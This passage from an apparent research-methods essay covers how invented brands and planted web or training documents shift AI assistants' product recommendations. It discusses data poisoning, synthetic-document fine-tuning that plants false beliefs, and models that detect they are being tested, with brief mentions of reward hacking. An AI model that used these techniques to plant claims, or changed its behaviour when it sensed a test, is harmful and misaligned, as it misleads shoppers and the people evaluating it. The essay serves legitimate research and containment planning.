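Morrowen appeared in answers to two of the 15 questions, and only on ChatGPT, one of the three assistants tested. If all three received every question with web search on, it appeared in two of 45 combinations, or 4.4%. The newsletter Boys Club called it "the fake brand that ChatGPT fell for". MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026), a summary of a story in the magazine Inc., reported that "ChatGPT and other LLMs" had recommended it, though no other model in the test did.

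Repeating questions is particularly important because recommendations vary so much. In a study by the research company SparkToro, covered by MediaPost, 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI a total of 2,961 times. The chance of getting the same list of brands twice from ChatGPT or Google's AI was below 1 in 100. A single brand may appear much more consistently than a whole list does, but four answers are too few to show whether it does.

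The delay is probably Burke's most useful finding for other experimenters. A seven-day test would have recorded Morrowen as a complete failure. The 40 posts that Liu and colleagues placed on a self-hosted site may also have only needed more time. A report of "no citations" should always state how long the test ran.

The time a new page takes to influence AI answers can vary widely. In Search Engine Land, a trade publication, Lawrence Hitches describes publishing a list of the best search-optimisation agencies in Sydney that included Hitches's own website. The site appeared in AI answers within two weeks. Because an existing agency's reputation might have helped, Hitches repeated the test with an invented business. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of technology journalists in a hot-dog championship, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries cited it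 in under 24 hours. Very few other pages would have answered questions about the championship.

### The mix of narrow and broad questions

Narrow questions would remain a problem even with a larger sample than Burke's. Search Engine Land published another test of an invented brand that shows why the choice of questions matters. According to Searchless's *Can a Fake Brand Win in AI Search?*, Bogdan Babiak began publishing pages about the brand in March 2026 and followed ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and two Google search features for a month.

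The Marketing Tutor's *The Experiment That Proved AI Visibility Search Rewards Availability Over Truth* (2026) credits the test to SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking software, and describes the brand as dominating AI citations within 30 days in a real market with established competitors. If the brand gained its visibility on questions that only its own pages could answer, the citations don't show that AI search favors availability over truth, because there was no true alternative to cite. They also wouldn't show that the brand took attention from its competitors.

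The mixture of questions can determine the headline figure almost entirely. If *w* is the share of narrow questions, then:

overall rate = *w* × rate for narrow questions + (1 − *w*) × rate for broad questions

Suppose a service cites an invented brand in 80% of answers to narrow questions and 1% of answers to broad ones. If nine out of ten questions are narrow, the overall rate is 72.1%. If one in ten is narrow, the rate is 8.9%. The service behaves the same way in both cases, and collecting thousands more answers would make each figure more precise without closing the gap between them.

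### A closed test that sounds like a live one

The marketing agency Fractl ran its test on simulated search results, not the live web. According to ConsumerAffairs, a consumer news site, Fractl invented a company with no website or customers and placed it beside five real competitors in those results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Two others did so less often or added warnings. Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, was the only one that consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company.

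In this closed test, the researchers supplied the company to the models. The 94% to 100% is how often the models recommended it once they had it, so it can't show how often a company with no website would appear in real search results. Its meaning also depends on how many companies the models recommended. If they usually listed all six, a rate near 100% would show that they failed to check whether the company existed, but not that they preferred it. ConsumerAffairs doesn't give the rates for the five real companies, which would settle this.

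Fractl's result helps to interpret the Morrowen test. If a model recommends almost any plausible company in its search results, the main obstacle is getting into those results, and a narrow question makes that much easier. Burke's data fit this explanation but can't confirm it without a record of which pages ChatGPT retrieved for the 13 questions where Morrowen was absent. ChatGPT may have retrieved Morrowen's site and recommended better-known brands instead.

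### Choosing the questions before the text

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by deciding on the questions before they write the pages. Kriplani and Wang didn't show the altered sentences to the model that wrote their questions. Similarly, someone who knows the type of product but hasn't seen the site can write the questions for a live-web test. The questions should range from broad to specific, with a separate result for each level. The table uses Morrowen as an example.

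| Question | Example | What a mention would show |
|---|---|---|
| Names the brand | What is Morrowen deodorant? | The service found a page about it, provided the answer contains a planted detail |
| Matches an unusual detail on the site | Which deodorant should I use if both baking soda and magnesium irritate my skin? | The page can win where few others compete |
| States an ordinary need | Which deodorant is good for sensitive skin? | The brand can compete with established products |
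| Names only the category | What is the best natural deodorant? | The brand can reach the answers in which well-known names usually dominate |

Each level needs several differently worded questions, since a single wording may happen to match the page. The team should ask these questions before publishing the page, then repeat them afterward in fresh sessions, on more than one account and over several weeks. It should also record when each service first retrieved a page, first cited it and first used a marker. If a service retrieves the page for every question but recommends the brand only for the narrow ones, competition from other products is the likely reason. If it never retrieves the page for broad questions, the test has measured the search system and does not show whether the model would recommend the brand after reading the page.

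## Running the test through training data

A model can recommend a brand whose name it learned in training without finding any page about it. To test this, researchers write documents about an invented brand, train a model on them, and ask it questions without including the documents in the prompt. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most teams take an existing model and train it a little further, which is called fine-tuning.

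Suppose the documents say that Kervino, the invented running-shoe brand, makes its soles from cork. If the trained model says the soles are cork and a copy that wasn't trained on the documents doesn't, the answer must come from the documents.

An untrained copy can still guess cork, which is not a very unusual material. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) dealt with guessing by having GPT-4o write documents about invented events, then answer questions about them with and without the relevant document. Their multiple-choice tests used only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document. The date of a model's training can also rule out prior knowledge. Anthropic ran some of its training experiments on Claude models whose initial training predated the publication of the test scenario.

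### Seven invented assistants

The chatbot experiment in *Taken out of context* initially failed. The team trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 identical copies of a short description of each chatbot. The team asked 100 questions per chatbot, giving the chatbot's name but not its task. The model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without the training, and the team attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When the team replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, the model behaved as described 17% of the time.

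A harder version required models to combine two facts from separate documents: that an invented company called Latent had released Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. The question mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9% across the seven chatbots.

The team also found that models learn such facts in one direction. After training on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model did not produce Smith's name when prompted with "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". This is a serious problem for brand experiments because documents tend to start with the brand ("Kervino makes running shoes"), while shoppers start with the product. A model might describe Kervino perfectly but never suggest it, so the documents should include sentences in both orders.

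In another experiment, the team trained a control model on the same documents minus every description of Pangolin. The team then trained both models to write film reviews, giving a reward for positive reviews and a much larger one for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 steps, the model trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time, while the control never found the larger reward. Since the two sets of documents differed by less than 10%, the Pangolin descriptions almost certainly caused the gap.

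### Teaching a model a false claim

More recent work uses far more text. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true, and researchers train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, usually one at a time. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens (word fragments) with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim with one model and $16 with a cheaper one.

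They measured how deeply the model had absorbed a claim in three ways:

- **Use in other tasks.** After training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its recent training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
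- **Internal signals.** They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity, then applied them to the new claim.

Plausible claims did well on all three. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A stricter probe test on a smaller model detected none of the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended.

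An invented brand resembles those later events because nothing in the earlier training data contradicts it. A model should therefore accept fairly easily that Kervino exists and uses cork, but it may resist the claim that Kervino outsells Nike.

High scores for plausible claims can also mislead. The untrained model already agreed with many of the claims about later events, and it declined to answer open questions about them 50% of the time, compared with 20% after training. Slocum and colleagues excluded these non-answers. In a brand experiment, non-answers belong in the denominator, because a model that goes from "I don't know this brand" to describing it has changed in the way the experiment is meant to detect.

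### How many documents, and how varied

In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models typically began to side with a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing more. For one implausible claim, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the model's agreement from 80% to 50%.

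Variety hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in other tasks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a similar pattern with invented events. Models trained on structured lists of facts memorised most of the lists but improved least on multiple-choice questions. Models trained on varied news articles, blog posts and other documents improved more. A team that tests only direct recall could easily conclude that variety doesn't matter.

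Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. This made no clear difference, so a brand experiment probably gains nothing by using the name of a real laboratory. Models can still learn to rely on a source if other training text confirms its claims. In *Taken out of context*, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. When examples in the training data matched one outlet's descriptions 75% of the time, the model's behavior matched that outlet's descriptions for 92% of the chatbots for which it had no examples.

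A team can study the effect of repetition by including many invented names in one training run. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) describes a training set of invented biographies in which a few subjects appear often and most appear rarely. A team could do the same with 20 invented brands, randomly assigning a frequency to each name, and plot recall against the number of documents that mention each brand.

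### A brand that nobody promotes

Training a model on one invented thing can make it more likely to rate others as real. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether 24 invented things, such as the company Quillon Dynamics and the Ondari River, were real or fictional. The original model gave them an average 0.8% probability of being real. The average rose to 34.3% across 25 models, each fine-tuned on synthetic documents about a different false claim. Confidence in real things stayed at about 95%.

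Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a similar spillover when they left a third of their invented events out of training. Accuracy on questions about those events rose nearly as much as on questions about the events in the training documents. A model trained only on ordinary web text did not improve. The team couldn't tell how much of the gain came from learning facts and how much from learning the style of the documents.

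A brand experiment therefore needs more than an untrained copy.

| Comparison | What it accounts for |
|---|---|
| The same model before training | Correct guesses and existing preferences |
| A copy trained on ordinary web text only | The effects of further training as such |
| An invented brand absent from the documents | A greater readiness to accept any unfamiliar name |
| An invented brand with equally many neutral documents | Familiarity with a name, as opposed to praise for the product |

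If the control brand is absent from the training data, the team can subtract the change in its recommendation rate from the change in the promoted brand's, as in a before-and-after test on the live web. If training raises the promoted brand's rate from 10% to 30% and the control's from 10% to 18%, the effect is 12 percentage points. This works only if the prompt lists both brands. In answers to an open question, the control would almost never appear, so its rate would stay near zero even if the model had become more likely to recommend unfamiliar brands.

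### From knowing a brand to recommending it

None of these experiments measured whether a model recommends an invented brand after training on documents about it. The closest is Graf and colleagues' work on pairs of real companies, which also included Citroën and Renault, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short texts that favoured one company, for reasons such as safety or cost, and mixed 40 of them into the training data of models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They used the other 20 to test whether a model gave a higher probability to the original text or to the same text with the company names swapped.

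The planted texts shifted the models towards the favoured company. Much of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the model with 709 million parameters kept under 15%. A preference in a raw model may therefore be much weaker by the time people use it as an assistant.

Later training can also create preferences. Parikh followed three open models through each stage of training. During preference optimisation, when a model learns which of two answers is better, the probability of choosing the brand that models usually pick over the one they usually name rose by 11 to 24 points. The data for that stage contained almost no brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for one model, the better answer named the usual pick only three times.

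Fine-tuning a finished assistant adds the team's documents after this stage, whereas ordinary web text comes before it. Some developers publish copies of their models from each stage, so a team could instead add its documents to an early copy and run the remaining stages itself. This would cost more but would better show what happens when a brand's pages enter the original training data.

The documents should also avoid describing what assistants recommend. Hu, Wright and colleagues report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing a behaviour of Claude's without demonstrating it could make that behaviour more or less common. A document saying that AI assistants love Kervino might influence the model by describing how assistants behave, and the experiment would then no longer measure the effect of information about shoes.

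Recall, preference and unprompted mention each need their own test, and questions about unrelated subjects provide a check.

| Test | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What are Kervino's soles made of? | Share of correct answers |
| Preference | Which of these two equally specified shoes should I buy? | Share choosing Kervino, with both list orders |
| Unprompted mention | Can you recommend a running shoe? | Mention rate and recommendation rate |
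| Unrelated question | How do I fix a leaking tap? | Mention rate, which should be zero |

The question about a leaking tap is useful because heavy training can make a model bring up its new subject even in unrelated answers. Slocum and colleagues had this problem until they mixed in web pages and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document. If a model mentions Kervino in plumbing advice, its mentions of Kervino in shopping advice are weak evidence of a preference.

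For the preference test, a team with access to the model's internals can read the probability of each name directly, as Parikh did, instead of sampling hundreds of answers. The team should still sample some answers, because the main change in one of Parikh's models appeared at different stages under the two methods.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model trained on synthetic documents may only be playing a role, or may show a belief only in some contexts. Role-play matters less in a brand experiment, because the outcome being measured is the recommendation, whatever the reason for it. Dependence on context matters a great deal, so the test questions should resemble real shoppers' questions rather than the training documents.

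### How concentrated the text is

Half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' training mixture supported the false claim. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 5% invented material, after finding that 50% and 100% apparently led models to memorise the text without learning anything they could apply elsewhere. Graf and colleagues used less, between 0.001% and 0.1% of all training tokens, but their largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is still 52 million. Those tokens came from only 40 short texts, so each text must have appeared many thousands of times.

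An invented brand with a three-page website might contribute 1,500 tokens to a training set of a trillion. That is 0.00000015%, or nearly 7,000 times less than the smallest share Graf and colleagues tested. Researchers can use fine-tuning to study what a model can learn from concentrated text and to compare one kind of document with another, but not to show that a small website would affect a commercial model.

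The website might not reach the training data. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 71.9% of comments planted on web pages remained after a program extracted the text, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the quality filters. A comment on a page that a crawler has already collected therefore has about a 4% chance of passing both steps. The chance would be different for a brand's own site, so the team would need to estimate it separately.

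### Containing the model and the documents

A model trained to recommend Kervino will recommend it to anyone who uses the model. The team should therefore keep the model off public services and shared model libraries, restrict access to it, and state what it is in its name and description. Slocum and colleagues, like Sutradhar and Roger, trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that leave the original model unchanged and are easy to store separately and delete. The team should also keep the model's answers out of other training sets, since Parikh cites research in which models acquired traits from the models that generated their data.

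The documents need similar care because they have to look real. Sutradhar and Roger removed placeholders, hedging and other signs that their documents were synthetic, so a leaked copy could pass for genuine coverage. A visible warning in each document might change what the model learns. One way round this may be to treat the warning as Slocum and colleagues treated their tag, which they excluded from the text that the model learned to predict. A long, unique identifying string in the same position would let other developers find the documents and filter them out.

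Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their invented events and the code that generates them. Later models may learn the published names, so a team repeating the experiment can use the code to make a new set.

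## Checking whether the result holds for real brands

An invented brand makes a clean test because the model learned nothing about it in training. But shoppers mostly ask about markets full of brands that were in the training data, and what a model learned about those brands affects which ones it recommends. A text that makes a model more likely to recommend an invented brand may have much less effect for a real one.

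Part of the difference is arithmetic. Chu and Hou's invented clinical trial raised an unknown product's win rate from about 4% to 73%, which multiplied its odds of winning (wins divided by losses) by about 66. The table applies the same multiplier to products that start with higher win rates.

| Win rate without the text | Win rate with the text | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 73% | 69 |
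| 50% | 98.5% | 48.5 |
| 96% | 99.9% | 3.9 |

The text multiplies the odds by the same factor in every row, but its effect in percentage points looks large for a newcomer and close to zero for a market leader, so it helps to report both measures. The factor may also differ for real brands, since a model that knows a brand might give less weight to a new claim about it. Only a test with real names can show whether it does.

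### A preference that decides ties

Two of Chu and Hou's results fit a weak preference for the known brand, although they seem to contradict each other. With identical specifications, the known brand won all 670 trials, but an invented brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to win half the time. If nothing else separates ten products, even a slight preference for one name can decide every trial, but a small difference in ratings can outweigh that preference.

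The 0.075 is an estimate. Chu and Hou drew a straight line between the invented product's win rates with equal ratings (6.0%) and with a 0.1-star advantage (64.3%):

0.1 × (50 − 6.0) ÷ (64.3 − 6.0) ≈ 0.075 stars

By the same method, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews would also win half the trials.

Models varied widely around these averages. With a 0.1-star advantage, the invented product won 83% of the time with Gemini and 22% with Claude. Claude has no threshold for ratings because the invented product's win rate never reached 50%. The threshold also depends on the rival. In the follow-up, it was about 0.07 stars against Duracell batteries and 0.13 against Anker cables.

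### Why "1.2% of the variation" can mislead

In Chu and Hou's ranking trials, brand names explained 1.2% of the variation in rank and specifications explained 82.4%, partly because the catalogue included both very good and very bad products.

The next table uses the published average ranks to show how the shares change with the levels tested. Its figures differ from the published ones because it weights every combination equally and covers only the variation between the averages.

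| Specification levels included | Share due to specifications | Share due to name | Share due to their interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, medium and low | 90.5% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| High and medium | 43.6% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Medium only | – | 100% | – |

Leaving out the low specification raises the name's share from 3.7% to 28.2%, although the models' answers don't change. Even with all three levels, specifications count for about 24 times as much as names in these averages, compared with 69 times in the published shares, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The number of places a name gains at each level is more informative than a single percentage.

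### What retrieval does to a known name

In Chu and Hou's small retrieval test, the known brand lost its advantage because it rarely got through a search step that kept only five of ten products. Its average rank for similarity to the shopper's request was 8.5 out of ten. It got through in only 11 trials, all about moisturisers in English, where a rival's added marketing text happened to lower that rival's score.

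The test does not show that search removes the advantage of a famous name, because it used one similarity measure, had no second round of ranking, and did not let the model write its own search queries. Chen and Koudas found that the model's choice of queries matters a lot in ChatGPT. When the model already associated a brand with a question, it included the brand in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. Websites that the model could name from memory also ranked higher in its search results, and had 1.6 times the odds of being cited as other websites at the same rank. A closed test with a basic retrieval step can therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

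### The same page under different names

Monaco and colleagues swapped names on full product pages, which are closer to what a model reads when it searches. For each of 24 questions, they altered whichever of the five pages had ranked nearest the middle in a trial run, so that it could move up or down. They showed each page equally often in every position. The table shows how many places the altered page gained in each comparison.

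| Comparison | Places gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True brand and product name, against invented ones | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| True brand, against an invented one (both with an invented product name) | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Less popular real brand, against an invented one (both with an invented product name) | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| More popular real brand, against a less popular one (both with an invented product name) | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |
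| Rewritten page, against the original text | 0.02 | −0.001 to 0.049 |

The first row is the difference between average ranks of 3.21 and 3.65. For comparison, listing the page first instead of last raised it by 0.27 places. The true names improved the ranking with all four models, by 0.24 places with DeepSeek up to 0.57 with GPT-5.5, and in all four sectors, by 0.26 places in sport up to 0.68 in fashion and beauty.

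This advantage is much smaller than 670 wins out of 670. One likely reason is that the five pages described different products, so the models had plenty of other information to use. This result is probably a better guide to ordinary shopping questions, though web search was switched off, so the models couldn't look for reviews.

Switching from an invented brand to a real one changed the results, but popularity among the real brands made no clear difference. Even the less popular brands, which included Neutrogena, Wilson and Zurich, were familiar enough to have appeared in the models' own answers to the same questions. The experiment therefore shows that a moderately known brand beats an invented one, but it didn't test brands that models have barely encountered.

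Models still identified the brand behind the masked page in 38% of their guesses, from 14% for DeepSeek to 65% for Gemini. How often models recognised a page was unrelated to the overall advantage of the true names, but it was related to the advantage of the real product name, which was 0.24 places on the pages that models recognised more often and 0.03 on the other 11. A team that adapts a real page should therefore report results separately for pages that models can and can't identify.

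### Rewording a page and adding a claim

The last row of the table gives the result for three kinds of rewriting that Monaco and colleagues tested. One put the decisive information first and added headings and lists, another made the text more fluent, and the third made it sound more authoritative. The researchers used a second model to check that each version had the same facts as the original. On average, the rewrites gained 0.02 places, and the interval rules out a gain of more than 0.05.

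That is compatible with the large effect of Chu and Hou's invented trial, because the trial gave the model a new reason to choose the product, while the rewrites only presented existing reasons differently. The context also differed. A new claim can easily decide a choice between two otherwise identical products, but on a full page it is only one of dozens of facts that could affect the choice. Filandrianos and colleagues' weaker results with long Amazon listings are consistent with this.

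Neither experiment separates these explanations, because each tested only one kind of change in one kind of setting. A team could separate them by testing rewording and an added claim in both short matching descriptions and full pages. If the added claim still had an effect on full pages, and rewording had no effect in either setting, new information would be the cause.

The rewriting results also include a direct check on invented brands. Rewriting gained 0.016 places under the true names and 0.023 under the invented ones, which is not a significant difference, so testing only invented brands would have led to the same conclusion. But this was a fairly easy test to pass because rewriting had almost no effect under any name. A large effect found with invented brands might not hold as well for real ones.

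### Known names can also hurt

Chen and Koudas found that showing a real brand's name can lower its ranking, so an invented brand is not always the worst case. They gave small models from the ChatGPT and Gemini families profiles of five internet providers or business-software firms, with the brand names either shown or masked. The facts, wording and length stayed the same. With the names shown, ChatGPT's model put the cable company Spectrum in its top three 33 percentage points less often. Google Fiber gained 12 points and Loopio, a small software firm, gained 16.

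Many of the questions were about fibre internet, and the model apparently ranked Spectrum lower because it is known as a cable company. In another version, the model was told that the names were random and carried no information. The same profile still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another, so telling a model this doesn't stop names from affecting its answers.

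In ordinary recommendations, too, models often choose a brand other than the most famous one. Parikh found that models included the brand they would name first in 83% of their recommendation lists but made it their final pick only 31% of the time, often choosing a smaller or more specialised brand instead, such as DuckDuckGo over Google. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that six models frequently left out large brands when asked only about a category. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, they tended to recommend premium brands. Some of the missing brands appeared once the prompt described what the shopper needed, so the models evidently had information about them.

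A comparison with one famous brand is therefore a weak test. The models in Chu and Hou's experiment have plenty of information about CeraVe and often recommend it. Results could be very different for a brand that models have plenty of information about but rarely recommend. Before choosing real brands, researchers should measure how much information a model has about each one and how often it recommends the brand without any added text.

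### Do models penalise unknown names?

CeraVe's perfect record may mean that the models favour CeraVe, or that they avoid names they have never seen. If they avoid unfamiliar names, an invented brand in an experiment is at a disadvantage that an established small company might not have.

Chu and Hou argue against a general penalty for unknown brands. With such a penalty, an unknown brand should need a large quality advantage to beat a famous one, but the advantage needed was small. The penalty should also be the same whichever famous brand the unknown one faces, but Anker was harder to beat than Duracell.

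Neither reason rules out a small penalty. Suppose a known name is worth *b* stars to a product and an unknown one costs it *p* stars. The rating advantage that the unknown product needs is:

threshold = *b* + *p*

A low threshold means that the bonus and the penalty *p* add up to a small number, but *p* may still be above zero. The thresholds of 0.13 for Anker and 0.07 for Duracell could come from bonuses of the same size with no penalty, or from bonuses of 0.08 and 0.02 with a penalty of 0.05. If the penalty is the same for cables and batteries and Duracell's name does no harm, *p* can be anything from 0 to 0.07.

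Claude's results fit the argument worst. If a low threshold is evidence against a penalty, Claude's lack of any threshold for ratings is evidence for one. But Claude did not reject unknown products outright. When the invented product had clearly better specifications overall, the known brand won only 3% of trials across the three models. Even if all those wins came from Claude, it would have chosen the known brand in about 9% of its trials.

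Monaco and colleagues' results look more like a penalty for invented brands, since their models separated invented brands from real ones but not popular brands from less popular ones. But all the real brands may have been well enough known to get the same bonus.

Several controls would help to settle this.

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A neutral label, such as "Product 4", in place of the name | Whether the known name gains, the invented name loses, or both |
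| A real brand launched after the model's training data ended | Whether an invented name does as well as a genuine newcomer's |
| An obscure real brand that was in the training data | Whether a little knowledge is enough to remove the disadvantage |
| A list of invented brands only, with "none of these" as an option | Whether models avoid unknown products when there is no famous alternative |

Of these, only the neutral label can separate a bonus for known names from a penalty for invented ones. For example, if a product wins 50% of trials as "Product 4", 70% under a known name and 40% under an invented one, the bonus is 20 percentage points and the penalty is 10. The rest of the list has to stay the same in all three cases. A label like "Product 4" may look odd beside ordinary names, so it is worth trying more than one neutral label.

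Tests with newly launched brands address the more practical question of whether an invented brand is a good stand-in for a real company that models haven't heard of. Monaco and colleagues propose running these tests with web search on. Running them with search off first would help, because a model that can search may find the real company's website and reviews but nothing about the invented one. The new names need the same screening as invented ones, because a model may already know something about a recently launched company.

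Lists of only invented brands can't measure the penalty for invented names, because it applies equally to every product. A "none of these" option shows whether the penalty is large enough to make the model recommend nothing. The rate of "none" answers needs to be compared with the rate for a list of real brands, since some models may choose "none" often whatever the names are.

### Whether models notice the test

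A model can notice that a brand doesn't seem to exist, or that the whole conversation is a test. Leaving out a brand that seems not to exist may be appropriate. Claude Fable 5 left out Fractl's invented company because it couldn't verify that the company existed, and the same caution about a doubtful real firm would help a shopper. Noticing the test is a more serious problem for the experiment, because the model may then answer differently from how it would answer a customer.

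Recent models are good at spotting tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both tests and real use. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was rated as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of three large companies did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six open models also differs between test prompts and ordinary ones.

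Models mention their suspicions much less often. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated safety assessment, especially in strange scenarios. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examined the written reasoning of 15 models and found that 11 mentioned a test in under 5% of cases in every condition. Removing those cases hardly changed the main result. The lack of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test, since it may notice one without mentioning it.

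None of these experiments involved shopping, and brand tests often have their own obvious signs of being tests. For example, ten products that all have exactly 5,000 reviews would look strange. A scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) marks scenarios down for generic company names and obviously fake telephone numbers. Reserved telephone numbers and .example addresses protect strangers, but they may also reveal that the scenario is a test. In a closed test, the easiest solution is to leave out contact details.

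The comparison can still be valid if a model detects that it is being tested. If detecting the test makes the model choose the famous brand 10 percentage points more often both with and without the altered text, the effect cancels out when researchers subtract one rate from the other. The result is distorted if the altered text makes the model more likely to detect the test, or if detecting the test changes how the model responds to the text. An invented trial with near-unanimous approval from dermatologists could well have both effects.

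It also matters why a model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by a task from suspicion caused by an artificial setting. If a simple request for the best deodorant makes a model wonder whether it is in a test, real shoppers' requests will too, and the result still applies to those requests. If the identical review counts make the model suspicious, the result may not apply.

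Researchers can check for these problems in three ways.

The team should read the answers and count doubts about the brand separately from remarks about a test. The grading instructions in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) make a similar distinction between recognising a hypothetical task and recognising a test. They require a word-for-word quotation as evidence, and don't count a model that merely questions what the user wants. The team should then report the effect both with and without the flagged answers, because if the text causes the suspicion, dropping those answers removes part of the text's effect.

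After the experiment, the team starts a fresh session, shows the model conversations from the experiment mixed with real shopping conversations, and asks which are tests. The real conversations provide a baseline. If the model calls 80% of the experiment's conversations tests but also 75% of the real ones, the 80% is little evidence that it can recognize the experiment. Both sets should have a similar format, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that apparent awareness may only be a reaction to how a prompt looks.

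Li and colleagues published 20 questions for this purpose, and chose up to five for each model because a question that worked well on one model could be nearly useless on another. They found that models rated transcripts differently depending on which model had written them, so the same model should write the answers in both sets. The method assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has yet verified.

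The team can make part of the experiment more realistic by repeating some trials with uneven review counts, an ordinary request and no demand for a single letter at the end. It can also replay a real conversation and add the test question at the end, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes.

This last check is the most useful, because it measures whether the recommendation changes. Anthropic tried something similar with tests of whether models cheat on tasks. Researchers gave real instructions and code to the AI system that builds the tests. A judge then found the tests more realistic than real use in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. The same may not be true of brand recommendations, but the result shows that an unrealistic test can still produce much the same result as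 a more realistic one.

### Finding where the effect changes

No single experiment can show that a result holds for real brands in general. A team can instead vary the conditions most likely to matter and report where the effect grows, shrinks or reverses, but it needs to vary at least four of them.

1. **Familiarity.** Use several invented names, newly launched brands, obscure real brands and well-known ones. Check what each model knows about every name, because search popularity is only a rough guide.
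2. **Category.** Include products that are easy to compare, such as cables, and ones that are hard to judge before buying, such as skincare. Chu and Hou repeated their basic brand test with cables and batteries, but not their tests of persuasive claims.
3. **Model.** Test models from different companies and report each one separately.
4. **Setting.** Compare short matching descriptions with full pages, and add a retrieval step. If the claim is about deployed services, a live-web test is also necessary, and its topic should already have competing pages, since Liu and colleagues got fewer citations where coverage existed.

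The names should rotate across the same product profiles, as in Chen and Koudas's experiment, so that a well-known brand doesn't also have the better product. The added claim should be harmless, such as a longer warranty, because some of the names belong to real companies.

Four levels of familiarity, six categories, three models and two settings make 144 combinations. Collecting ten answers with the text and ten without it for each combination would take 2,880 calls, fewer than many of the experiments above. Ten answers are too few to conclude much about one combination, but the team can average over categories to compare levels of familiarity or settings. The table uses made-up numbers to show how the recommendation rate might change for one model.

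| Name on the product | Short matching descriptions | Full pages |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | +30 points | +8 points |
| Launched after training ended | +28 points | +7 points |
| Obscure but in the training data | +19 points | +5 points |
| Well known | +3 points | 0 points |

The team could then claim that the text helps brands the model doesn't know, that invented names give a good estimate for new companies, and that the effect is much smaller on full pages. It couldn't claim that the text would help a market leader. Before attributing the +3 to familiarity, the team should check whether the well-known brand's rate was already near 100%, which would have left little room for any text to raise it.

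Differences between rows need their own intervals. A common mistake is to conclude that two effects differ because the one for invented brands is significant and the one for real brands is not. Suppose the effect is 12 points with a margin of 5 for invented brands, and 6 points with a margin of 7 for real ones. If the estimates are independent, the difference is 6 points with a margin of √(5² + 7²) ≈ 8.6, so the true effects could easily be the same. The team would need more data to say that the text works better for invented brands.

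## Preventing harm to users, bystanders and the web

Inventing a brand protects real companies from most of the damage an experiment could do to them, but it does little to protect anyone else. A shopper who asks for a gift idea and is recommended a paperweight that doesn't exist wastes some time, and the real product it displaces loses a mention.

| Who could suffer | Does inventing the brand prevent it? | What else helps |
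|---|---|---|
| A company whose name the text uses | Yes, if nobody else uses the name | Web, domain and trademark searches |
| Real sellers in the same market | No, they can lose places in answers | A closed test, or a question few shoppers ask |
| People who read AI answers | No | A closed test, or a subject where errors cost little |
| Forum members and moderators | No | Keeping the text off forums |
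| Publishing platforms | No | Few posts, or pages on the team's own site |
| Search indexes and later training data | No | A short test and a lasting correction |
| People who act on health or safety claims | No | Leaving such claims out |

The number of misleading answers depends on how often strangers ask related questions:

misleading answers = related questions per day × share of answers that repeat a planted claim × days

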